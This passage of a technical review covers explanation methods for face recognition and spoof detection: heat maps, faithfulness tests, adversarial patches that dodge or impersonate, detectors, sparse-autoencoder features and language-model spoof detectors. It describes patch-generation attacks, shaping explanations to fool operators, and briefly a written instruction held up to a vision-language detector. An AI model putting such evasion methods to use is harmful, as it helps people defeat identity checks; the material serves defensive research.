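Here η is the step size. This changes each pixel value in proportion to its slope, unlike the fast gradient sign method. FAME then measures how much each pixel has changed, blurs the result and displays it as a heat map. The map shows where someone trying to avoid recognition would alter the picture. Raising the similarity instead gives a map of dissimilar regions.

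Zhang and Günther also used FAME to test an assumption behind class activation maps, a popular family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. These methods use a late layer of the network, where the image has become a 7 by 7 grid. They calculate how much each cell mattered and stretch the grid over the photograph. Stretching it this way assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it.

To check this, the researchers searched for the pixel changes that would bring a single cell's values to zero. In a shallow face network, each cell depended mostly on its own part of the image. In deeper networks, cells at the top of the grid drew on the centre of the face, so a stretched map could highlight the forehead when the information came from the nose. The researchers show this in a few example images and do not measure how often it happens, but even a few counterexamples mean that these maps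 are unreliable for deep networks.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

A map can look convincing without reflecting what the network does, for example by always highlighting the middle of the face. Lu and colleagues checked CorrRISE by applying it to a network with random weights, and it produced meaningless maps, as it should.

Researchers compare methods with deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, they hide the 10% of pixels that are most important according to the map, then 20%, and so on, and measure the matcher's accuracy each time. The score is the area under the accuracy curve. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% to 50%, the level expected from guessing, the score would be 75%. If it fell to 50% almost at once, the score would be close to 50%, so a lower score indicates a better map. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the most important pixels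 first, so a higher score is better.

The table shows Zhang and Günther's results for their largest network, which had to match frontal photographs with profiles.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 85.2% |
| FGGB | 58.7% | 90.9% |
| CorrRISE | 56.3% | 96.1% |
| FAME | 55.8% | 96.2% |

FAME's lead over CorrRISE is small, and CorrRISE had the better deletion score on distant surveillance pictures. FAME is slow because it needs hundreds of gradient steps. Zhang and Günther had to rebuild FGGB from its published description, so their results for it may not be exact. In its developers' own tests, FGGB was about as good as CorrRISE at showing similar regions and much better at showing dissimilar ones, where its deletion score on LFW was 44%, compared with 81% for CorrRISE.

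Zhang and Günther point out that the black squares used in these tests add sharp edges, which a network may treat as features, and that blurring may leave enough information for a match. More importantly for detecting attacks, all these scores come from photographs that had not been attacked.

In some of the CorrRISE examples, the maps marked face masks as dissimilar regions, so they might also expose a patterned accessory worn for dodging. They are less promising for detecting impersonation. In two cases where the network wrongly matched people who looked alike, the maps highlighted the nose and mouth, though less strongly than for a true match, and showed no clearly dissimilar region. An operator who saw such a map would have little reason to doubt the match.

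### Adversarial patches and activation maps

In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) examined activation maps of attacked images. They first built a network that generates an adversarial patch for any attacker-victim pair in a single pass, with no new optimisation for each victim.

This network is an encoder-decoder whose encoder converts a photograph of the attacker and one of the victim into internal maps at three resolutions. The decoder combines the coarsest maps and enlarges the result into a small colour patch in four steps, adding information from the victim's maps at each step. During training, the researchers pasted the patch at random places on the attacker's photograph and varied its shape, perspective and sharpness. For impersonation, they trained the network to raise the patched photograph's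 similarity to the victim, and to lower its similarity to the attacker if that similarity was above a set level. For dodging, they trained the network only to lower the similarity to the attacker.

These patches have harsh textures that attract attention. To make patches that look more natural, the researchers had the generator adjust a pretrained diffusion model's internal representation of a picture, and the model then produced the patch from it.

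They tested dodging on Market-1501, which contains 32,668 pictures of 1,501 pedestrians taken by six cameras. They trained the generator against a re-identification network called OSNet, and also tested the patches on a ResNet-50 that they had not used in training. The table shows mean average precision (the ranking measure explained earlier) and how often the top result was the right person.

| Patch | OSNet (white-box): precision | Top result right | ResNet-50 (black-box): precision | Top result right |
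|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 72% | 97% |
| Random pattern | 75% | 98% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarial | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Natural-looking | 5% | 9.2% | 43% | 87% |

The random pattern did little harm, so the adversarial patch did more than cover part of the person. It also transferred almost perfectly to the "unseen" network, possibly because the generator's encoder had a similar design (the researchers suggest a ResNet-50 for the encoder too). The natural-looking patch transferred poorly, and the system still ranked the right person first in 87% of searches. On a second pedestrian collection, DukeMTMC-reID, the adversarial patch reduced precision to 0.3%. Shrinking the patch to a third of its size raised precision from 0.3% to 60%.

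The researchers did all of this digitally, by pasting the patch onto the search picture. They describe no test in which the person also wears the patch in the stored pictures, which would be the harder case.

The patches worked less well for impersonation, succeeding in 54% of attempts against a ResNet-50 and 27% against FaceNet, the latter tested on faces from the CelebA-HQ collection. On FaceNet, they raised the average similarity to the victim from 0.18 to 0.48 but lowered the similarity to the attacker only from 0.75 to 0.69, so the altered pictures were still closer, on average, to the attacker than to the victim. Claudel and colleagues do not state the FMR at their threshold, so readers cannot tell how well the patches would work at the threshold a bank or border gate uses. They list lower success rates for other attacks, 4.7% for AdvHat and 9.1% for Sharif and colleagues' glasses,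 but elsewhere describe their own method as slightly weaker than the best existing attacks.

For their heat maps, they took the grid of values in the network's last feature layer and added up the squares of all the values in each cell:

Aᵢⱼ = Σ (F꜀,ᵢⱼ)², summed over all channels c.

In their examples, almost all of the activation is at the patch. They also plotted the templates in two dimensions, where a dodging patch moved the attacked pictures far from the attacker's other photographs.

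The paper's abstract presents the maps as a route to future countermeasures, but the researchers did not measure how well the maps detect attacks. They set no threshold for flagging a map as suspicious and report no detection or false alarm rate.

A detector could flag a picture when a single small region holds most of the activation. This would work only if sunglasses, a logo or a harmless random patch rarely had the same effect, and the paper does not compare these. Each map is also computed from only one photograph, so it shows where the network responds strongly but not which regions raised the similarity to the victim. The maps come from a late layer, so they also rely on the assumption about cells and pixels that Zhang and Günther found to fail in deep networks.

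### Detectors that use importance scores

Two older detectors do use this kind of explanation as their input, though on ordinary images. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, removed one pixel value at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted category fell. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the image without value i, the importance of that value is

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎).

In the ML-LOO experiments, these scores were more spread out for adversarial images than for clean ones. A simple detector can therefore measure the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores and flag the image if the gap is too wide. This fails when the attack makes the network very confident in its wrong answer, so the full version of ML-LOO also measures the spread of scores for neurons in the middle layers and combines the results.

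ML-LOO caught over 95% of the images from most attacks in the main test, with false alarms on 10% of clean images. It did much worse when the researchers varied how confident the network was in the wrong answer. It then caught 59% of the images made with Carlini and Wagner's method, and 34% of those where the network only slightly favored the wrong answer. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 25% of all the images made with that method.

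Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used SHAP, a method from game theory that divides credit for a result among the players who produced it. They treated the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer as the players. For each image, they calculated how much each neuron contributed to each possible category, and they trained a second network on these tables to tell clean images from attacked ones. In one example, the table for a picture of a car altered to pass as a cat had some features typical of cars and others typical of cats. When given a random pair of one attacked and one clean image, the detector scored the attacked image higher about 97% of the time.

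Both teams worked with small pictures of handwritten digits, animals and vehicles, and neither result comes from a biometric model. AmI is the closest test on faces. ML-LOO could be adapted to verification by replacing the category's probability with the similarity score. But removing one value at a time from a typical face image would take 37,632 passes through the network, compared with 3,072 for the colour pictures in Yang and colleagues' tests. Random masks, as in CorrRISE, would take less computation. Nobody has shown that the importance scores of attacked faces are also unusually spread out.

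### Explanations by frequency

A heat map shows where the important information is, but an adversarial pattern may be spread over the whole face. In *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, Huber and Damer (2024) instead examine how coarse or fine the important details are. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad shading and high frequencies for fine texture. They removed one band of frequencies at a time from both photographs being compared and measured how much the similarity changed.

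Suppose a pair has a similarity of 0.70, which falls to 0.50 without the coarse band, 0.60 without the medium band and 0.69 without the fine band. The drops are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01, so the coarse band accounts for 65% of their total, the medium band for 32% and the fine band for 3%.

In the examples from LFW, low and medium frequencies mattered most, and low frequencies mattered even more when the pictures were small. Removing frequency bands in order of measured importance raised the error rate faster than removing them at random, which suggests the measurements are faithful.

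Huber and Damer then compared 204 genuine photographs with about 1,000 morphs from each of three methods. For morphs, the importance was spread over more frequencies and varied more from picture to picture. These results are averages over many pictures, and the researchers built no detector, so it is unclear how well the measure would identify a single morph. They also did not test adversarial noise. A detector that looked for too much reliance on fine detail might catch ordinary noise attacks, but an attacker can concentrate on coarser patterns instead.

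### Networks that match faces piece by piece

The methods so far explain a network after its developers have trained it, and the explanation may be wrong. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, designed a network, RRFNet, whose similarity score is itself a sum over parts of the face. It cuts a 112 by 112 image into overlapping squares of 28 or 56 pixels a side, computes a list of numbers for each square separately, and averages the lists to get the template. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the lists for the squares of two photographs, the similarity is

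s = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ) / (‖Σᵢ aᵢ‖ · ‖Σⱼ bⱼ‖).

Every pair of squares makes a known contribution, so the heat map is part of the calculation and needs no approximation. The version with small squares uses 33 per photograph, so it compares 1,089 pairs. Comparing only squares in the same position would work badly when people turn their heads. In a collection of frontal and profile pictures, only about 20% of the squares were most similar to the square in the same position in the other picture.

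This restriction barely affected the network's accuracy. Average accuracy over seven collections was 95.1% with small squares and 95.5% with large ones, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary network trained with the ArcFace loss. An earlier design with similar restrictions reached only 92.8%. But training took 81 hours with small squares and 49 with large ones, compared with 17 for the ordinary network, and comparing a pair took two to three times as long. These accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often the network would err at the strict thresholds that banks and border gates need.

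RRFNet did better than three other explanation methods in deletion and insertion tests, but Ozturk and colleagues report no test against adversarial images. The design might limit the effect of a sticker or a pair of glasses, since these can change only the squares they touch. However, the network does not scale each square's list to the same length before averaging, so a pattern that produced a very long list for one square could make that square dominate the template. An operator could look for this as an unusual concentration in one place on the heat map. Faint noise over the whole face would change every square, so it would not leave this sign.

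### Attackers who shape the map

The main objection to all these detectors is that an attacker can control the explanation along with the match. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes attacks on a classifier and its explanation method together, by someone with full access to both. An attacker without that access could train substitutes for them. Applied to face impersonation, the goal would be to

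maximise s(x′) − λ · ‖m(x′) − m*‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where m(x′) is the heat map of the altered photograph, m* is the harmless map that the attacker wants the operator to see, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

A rough calculation suggests that keeping the heat map unchanged weakens the attack only slightly. Suppose the map has 49 cells, the photograph has 37,632 values, and the similarity and the map both depend linearly on those values, with unrelated weights. Keeping all 49 cells fixed rules out 49 of the 37,632 independent directions in which the attacker can change the image. With a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the change, this reduces the effect on the similarity by less than 0.1%. Real maps are not linear, and they often depend on the same slopes as the similarity, so the true reduction is probably larger.

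Yang and colleagues also cite experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that small changes to an image can alter gradient-based maps. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) explain that these maps are closely connected to attacks. A gradient map shows the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, and the fast gradient sign method uses the same slopes to determine how to change the pixels.

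A good heat map can help an attacker as well as a defender. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025) mapped the most important regions of the face for 1,000 people on nine face recognition networks. Covering the 1% of pixels that mattered most lowered the similarity between photographs of the same person by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random positions. Covering the chosen positions also lowered similarity on other networks. The researchers hope to use such maps to design disguises for individuals.

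One reply to the objection is that the fragility comes from the network, not the map. Yang and colleagues cite Yeh and colleagues, who found that gradient-based maps of adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to small changes, and Chalasani and colleagues, who proved a similar result for a much simpler model. If so, a developer could make the maps more stable by making the network more robust, though this usually lowers accuracy and lengthens training.

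A defender could also make the map harder to predict, for instance by choosing new random masks for every comparison. The attacker would respond by averaging over many possible masks. Checking several layers, as ML-LOO does, should make the attack harder because the attacker has more values to control, though the linear example suggests that the defender would have to check a very large number of values to make it much harder.

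RRFNet is less open to this objection because its map and its score come from the same sum. An attacker cannot raise the score without raising the contribution of some pairs of squares, but he can still choose which pairs. A false match that drew on the eyes, nose and mouth in the usual proportions would have an ordinary heat map. None of the studies of face verification maps described here tested the maps against an attacker trying to produce such a match.

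## Readable features inside face templates, and written reasons for rejecting a spoof

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. If a map highlights the chin, the network may have responded to a beard, a scar or a pattern that no person would notice. Some researchers therefore try to identify readable features in the face template itself, and others train spoof detectors to produce written explanations of their decisions.

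### Rewriting a template as a few features

As noted earlier, traits separate better along directions in template space than along single numbers. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions. The first half of this small network turns a template x into a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero. The second half rebuilds the template by adding up a fixed direction d for each active feature:

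x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training makes x̂ resemble x while keeping few features active. No one specifies which traits the features should represent. The hope is that each common trait, such as a beard, will get its own feature because this allows faces to be described with the fewest active features.

The simplest sparse autoencoder penalises the sum of the feature values, which also shrinks values that should be large. A gated version avoids this by deciding separately which features are active and how strong they are. A TopK version keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an early use of the gated version on faces. In *FaceMINT* (2025), Rot, Jutreša and colleagues released a software library that applies several versions to face recognition networks.

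*SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller autoencoder on four networks: two trained with the AdaFace loss, one with ArcFace and one with CosFace. Training on about 17 million templates took around 20 minutes per network on one graphics card. The table compares this autoencoder with FaceMINT's TopK version on the two types of network that both papers used.

| Network | Method | Features available | Active per template | Similarity of rebuilt template to original |
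|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | SCOUT | 8,192 | 32 on average | 0.774 |
| AdaFace | FaceMINT | 65,536 | 400 | 0.9998 |
| Swin transformer | SCOUT | 8,192 | 32 on average | 0.828 |
| Swin transformer | FaceMINT | 65,536 | 200 | 1.0000 |

FaceMINT's version loses almost nothing, but a person would have to read 200 to 400 features to understand one template of 512 numbers. SCOUT's list of 32 features is manageable, but its rebuilt template has a similarity of 0.774 to the original, so about 40% of the original's squared length (1 − 0.774²) is missing. Todorov and colleagues accept this loss because they use the autoencoder to find features, not to replace the template.

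### How a feature gets its name

With FaceMINT, a person looks at the photographs that activate a feature most strongly, or at artificial images optimised to activate it, and decides what they have in common. SCOUT starts from the word instead. For "bald", CLIP, the network that links pictures with text, scores the training photographs against phrases such as "hairless head" and "thick hair". SCOUT takes the 1,024 photographs that fit best and the 1,024 that fit worst, and calculates each feature's selectivity:

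S = share of bald examples that activate it − share of the others that activate it.

A feature active in 900 of the bald examples and 50 of the others has a selectivity of 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83. For each of the ten most selective features, SCOUT selects the 10,000 photographs, each of a different person, that activate it most. It keeps the feature only if CLIP also classifies at least 80% of these people as bald.

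The method takes under five minutes per word and is not limited to a fixed list of traits. Its weakness is that it uses CLIP both to choose the examples and to check the result. If CLIP tended to confuse baldness with old age, a feature for old age could pass both tests as a feature for baldness.

### Changing one feature

To test a label, Todorov and colleagues add some of the feature's direction to a template and scale the result back to length one:

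x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖,

where d has length one and α sets the strength. They then turn the new template into a picture by template inversion and ask CLIP, using different phrases, how much more the face shows the trait. With α at 0.4, the average score for baldness rose by 0.28 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the network. For four other traits, two separately trained inverters gave changes in the same direction, so the effect probably doesn't come from one inverter's habits.

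They also compared SCOUT with StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, which edit the picture and then compute a new template. Each cell below gives the largest average gain in the trait that a method reached on enough photographs, then the similarity to the original template at that gain.

| Trait added | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
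| Glasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

SCOUT preserves identity much better by this measure, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers measured similarity at different stages. For the two image editors, they measured both gain and similarity on the edited picture. For SCOUT, they measured gain on the picture but similarity on the template before inversion. SCOUT's similarity might have been lower if they had run its pictures back through the recognition network.

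In a harsher test, they changed one template in each genuine pair along every feature in turn, with α at 1. The four networks rejected 0.20% to 0.33% of genuine pairs without changes, and 0.63% to 0.73% with the most damaging feature. The threshold was lenient, however, with an FMR of 1 in 100, and the same edits would probably cause more rejections at the thresholds that banks use. If d is at right angles to both templates, setting α at 1 multiplies their similarity by 0.71. A pair at 0.70 falls to 0.49 and still passes the threshold of 0.34 used in earlier examples, but a pair at 0.45 falls to 0.32 and fails.

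### What a defender could do with named features

A sparse autoencoder splits a match score into parts. If y is the enrolled template and r is whatever the autoencoder leaves out of x, the similarity is

s = z₁(d₁ · y) + z₂(d₂ · y) + … + r · y.

A system could therefore check whether a match depends on features that are absent from the photograph. Suppose a clean-shaven man matches a bearded man's record with a score of 0.40, and the "beard" feature contributes 0.10 of that. A separate classifier detects no beard in the photograph. Without that feature, the score would be 0.30, which is below the threshold, so the system could flag the match.

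SCOUT's results suggest two difficulties. First, even the most damaging feature had little effect on matching, so a match seems to rest on many features at once, and the most informative ones may have no name. Second, the remainder r, which the features leave out, is large. If two AdaFace templates had nothing in common except an identical r, their similarity would still be about 0.40, so an attacker could in principle get a match from this unlabelled part. FaceMINT's larger autoencoder leaves out almost nothing, but it produces hundreds of features to check.

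An attacker might also change the features directly. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did this to language models in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. In one example, replacing one word or word fragment doubled the overlap between the features active for two unrelated texts. In most of their tests, they could manipulate the features without changing the model's own internal values much. Nobody has shown that this carries over to faces, but a feature-based defence would need a similar test.

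Todorov and colleagues did not test SCOUT on attacked faces. The generated faces described earlier, such as a woman's face that matches a man, would be a natural first test, because the visible traits contradict the match.

### Concept-SAE and attacked images

In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the closest experiment on attacked images. They reserve part of a sparse autoencoder for concepts chosen in advance, such as a beard, and train that part to predict whether each concept is present and where. The rest of the autoencoder learns features that are not specified in advance. Some tests used ImageNet, a collection of general pictures, and others used celebrity faces from CelebA. The networks under attack classified the faces as male or female, so the study does not directly test face matching.

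The detector treats each concept score s as a probability and measures how undecided it is, using the entropy:

H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

A concept score of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20, and a score of 0.5 has the maximum entropy of 0.69. Ding and colleagues expected attacked images to produce concept scores closer to 0.5. On faces, given one attacked and one clean image, their detector ranked the attacked one as more suspicious 97% of the time for a vision transformer and 94% for a ResNet-18. Feature squeezing did so 62% and 57% of the time. On ImageNet, the new detector's rates were 95% and 87%.

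Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the measured entropies. For the ResNet on ImageNet, the average entropy in the layer the detector used was 0.186 for attacked images and 0.185 for all original images. With averages this close, a rate of 87% is possible only if the two sets of values are spread very differently. In two early layers of the transformer, attacks on ImageNet images lowered the entropy instead of raising it. On faces, the ResNet's average entropy in the chosen layer was 0.315 for attacked images and 0.307 for clean images that it misclassified, so the detector may not reliably distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake.

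The only attack tested was the fast gradient sign method, applied without knowledge of the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for an image that makes the network assign high confidence to the wrong concepts.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the concepts affect the network's output. When the researchers raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" in misclassified pictures of men and fed the rebuilt values back into the network, it classified many of the pictures correctly. Most of the spoof detectors described below have not had this kind of cause-and-effect test.

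### Spoof detectors that answer in words

A spoof detector normally returns a score. Several recent ones use a language model that accepts images and can add a sentence or paragraph of explanation. Existing spoof datasets provide only labels such as "print" or "mask", so the developers of these detectors first had to produce explanations for training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing*, captioned spoof images with an ordinary captioning program and kept only the captions containing a word that fitted the label, such as "screen" for a replayed video. They retrained the program on these captions so that it would mention the screen or paper more often, then used it to caption every spoof. They trained their detector, I-FAS, to answer the question "Is this photo of a real person?" with yes or no, followed by the caption.

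In *FaceShield*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave an existing model each picture and its correct label and asked it to write questions and answers, including reasons. They filtered these by keyword and by hand. FaceShield gives reasons, names the type of attack and draws a box around the spoofed area.

In *MS-MFAD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) relied more on people to prepare the evidence. Annotators coloured the suspicious regions, such as a distorted mouth or the ripples from a screen, in about 1,000 pictures of each of 16 attack types. Google's Gemini then wrote an explanation based on each picture and its coloured regions. Two other models scored each explanation, and people corrected those with conflicting scores.

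The table shows how the finished detectors performed on collections outside their training data. The overall error is the half total error rate, the average of the two error rates.

| Detector | Unseen test data | Overall error | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FAS | Eleven collections | 11.3% on average (1.1% to 28.2%) | Not given separately |
| FaceShield | Three collections, each left out in turn | 5.7% to 10.3% | Not given separately |
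| MS-MFAD, larger version | One collection of face forgeries | 35.9% | 10.0% |

The rows are not comparable because the test data differ. I-FAS and FaceShield each did better than older detectors in their own tests. The best earlier method averaged 18.7% error on the eleven collections, although it beat I-FAS on two of them. I-FAS did worst on a collection of realistic masks, with 28.2% error.

MS-MFAD rejected at most 0.35% of genuine images from familiar collections, but on the unseen collection it rejected 10.0% and missed 61.8% of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a general model with no training for the task, had a lower overall error on the unseen collection (20.6%), though it rejected 26% of genuine images. Yu and colleagues argue that customers mainly want few false rejections and reliable detection of known attacks. Those priorities may suit some operators, but an attacker can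 choose deepfake software that the detector was not trained on.

### Whether the reason causes the verdict

I-FAS decides whether a face is real from the probability of the word "Yes" at the start of the model's answer, before the model writes any explanation, so the verdict isn't based on the explanation. When the model accepts a face, the explanation is often something like "a woman standing in front of a wall", which isn't evidence that the face is real.

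Training on explanations did help. I-FAS had an average error of 14.5% when trained on yes-or-no labels alone, 14.2% with ordinary captions and 11.3% with captions that mention the spoof. The network therefore seems to learn what to look for from these captions, even though it does not use them when it decides.

FaceShield and MS-MFAD can generate reasons before the verdict, so the reasons could influence it. But giving reasons made no measurable difference to FaceShield's accuracy on familiar collections, which was 99.4% when it only classified and 99.3% when it also gave reasons. Wang and colleagues scored the reasons by how many words and phrases they shared with reference texts. A model that had been given the correct label generated those texts, so a high score shows that FaceShield learned to produce similar text, but not that the text describes what led to the verdict.

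A direct test would be to keep the picture fixed and edit the reason, for example by replacing "ripples on the cheek" with "natural skin texture". If the verdict never changed, it would not depend on the reason. Another test would be to remove the ripples from the picture and check whether the verdict changed. None of the three papers reports either test.

### Attacks on the language model

The I-FAS and FaceShield tests used existing collections of spoofs, which do not include images optimised to fool a language model. Yu and colleagues attacked their own model with full access to it, using projected gradient descent to change the pixels and make the model more likely to answer "real". They compared a version trained on explanations with one trained on a much larger set of short answers.

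| Test images | Training | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, screens and masks | Explanations | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| Photos, screens and masks | Short answers | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| Deepfakes | Explanations | 82.3% | about 75% |
| Deepfakes | Short answers | 99.9% | 79.3% |

The version trained on explanations lost less accuracy under attack than the other version, and Yu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning filters out the attack. But it was also less accurate before the attack, and on deepfakes it remained less accurate under attack. On the unseen collection, both versions fell to about 50% accuracy.

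The attack on the deepfake images also may not have worked properly, so the figures are weak evidence of robustness. Accuracy stayed at about 75% as the limit on the change rose from 16 brightness levels to the full range of 256, where a working attack should fool the model almost every time. The attack may have targeted the word "real" at a point where this version writes its observations instead of its verdict. Or many of the test images may have been genuine, so that pushing the model towards "real" would leave its answers correct.

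The attacks changed only pixels. A language model that reads images may also respond to writing in them, so someone could hold up a sign with an instruction to accept the face. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

### What human reviewers gain

A reviewer can check the detector's explanation against the image. If it reports a hand holding a tablet, the reviewer can confirm in seconds whether there is one. FaceShield's boxes can be checked in the same way, and on familiar collections they usually marked the right area. A wrong reason can also help a genuine customer appeal, because it shows the operator where the system made its mistake. Reasons that mention lighting or skin texture are harder to check, and a confident paragraph may persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong verdict.

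Experts gave a sample of MS-MFAD's training explanations an average of 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, logic and use of technical knowledge. These explanations had already passed the filters, so the rating is weak evidence of the quality of the explanations that the finished detector writes for unfamiliar pictures. None of the three teams reports comparing reviewers' decisions with and without explanations, a comparison an operator would need.

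Explanations may also be better for some people than for others. In *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023) examined this for heat maps, not written reasons. They trained three spoof detectors, one on both men and women, one on men only and one on women only. They made heat maps with Grad-CAM and a variant of it, and compared the maps in deletion and insertion tests on up to 30% of the pixels.

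All three detectors produced maps of different quality for men and women, even after the researchers corrected for the detectors' unequal accuracy. For the detector trained on both sexes, the gap was equivalent to roughly two percentage points of error, and the maps for women did better in the deletion test but worse in the insertion test. For the two detectors each trained on one sex, the gaps ranged from about two to six points, and in the deletion test each detector produced better maps for the sex it was trained on.

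The gaps for the detector trained on both are small, and Huber and colleagues give no margin of error for them. They suggest that the bias in the maps may come from the detector, in which case more balanced training data would help with both. None of these studies makes the same comparison for written reasons, although a language model could learn uneven descriptions from its captions as well as from its pictures.
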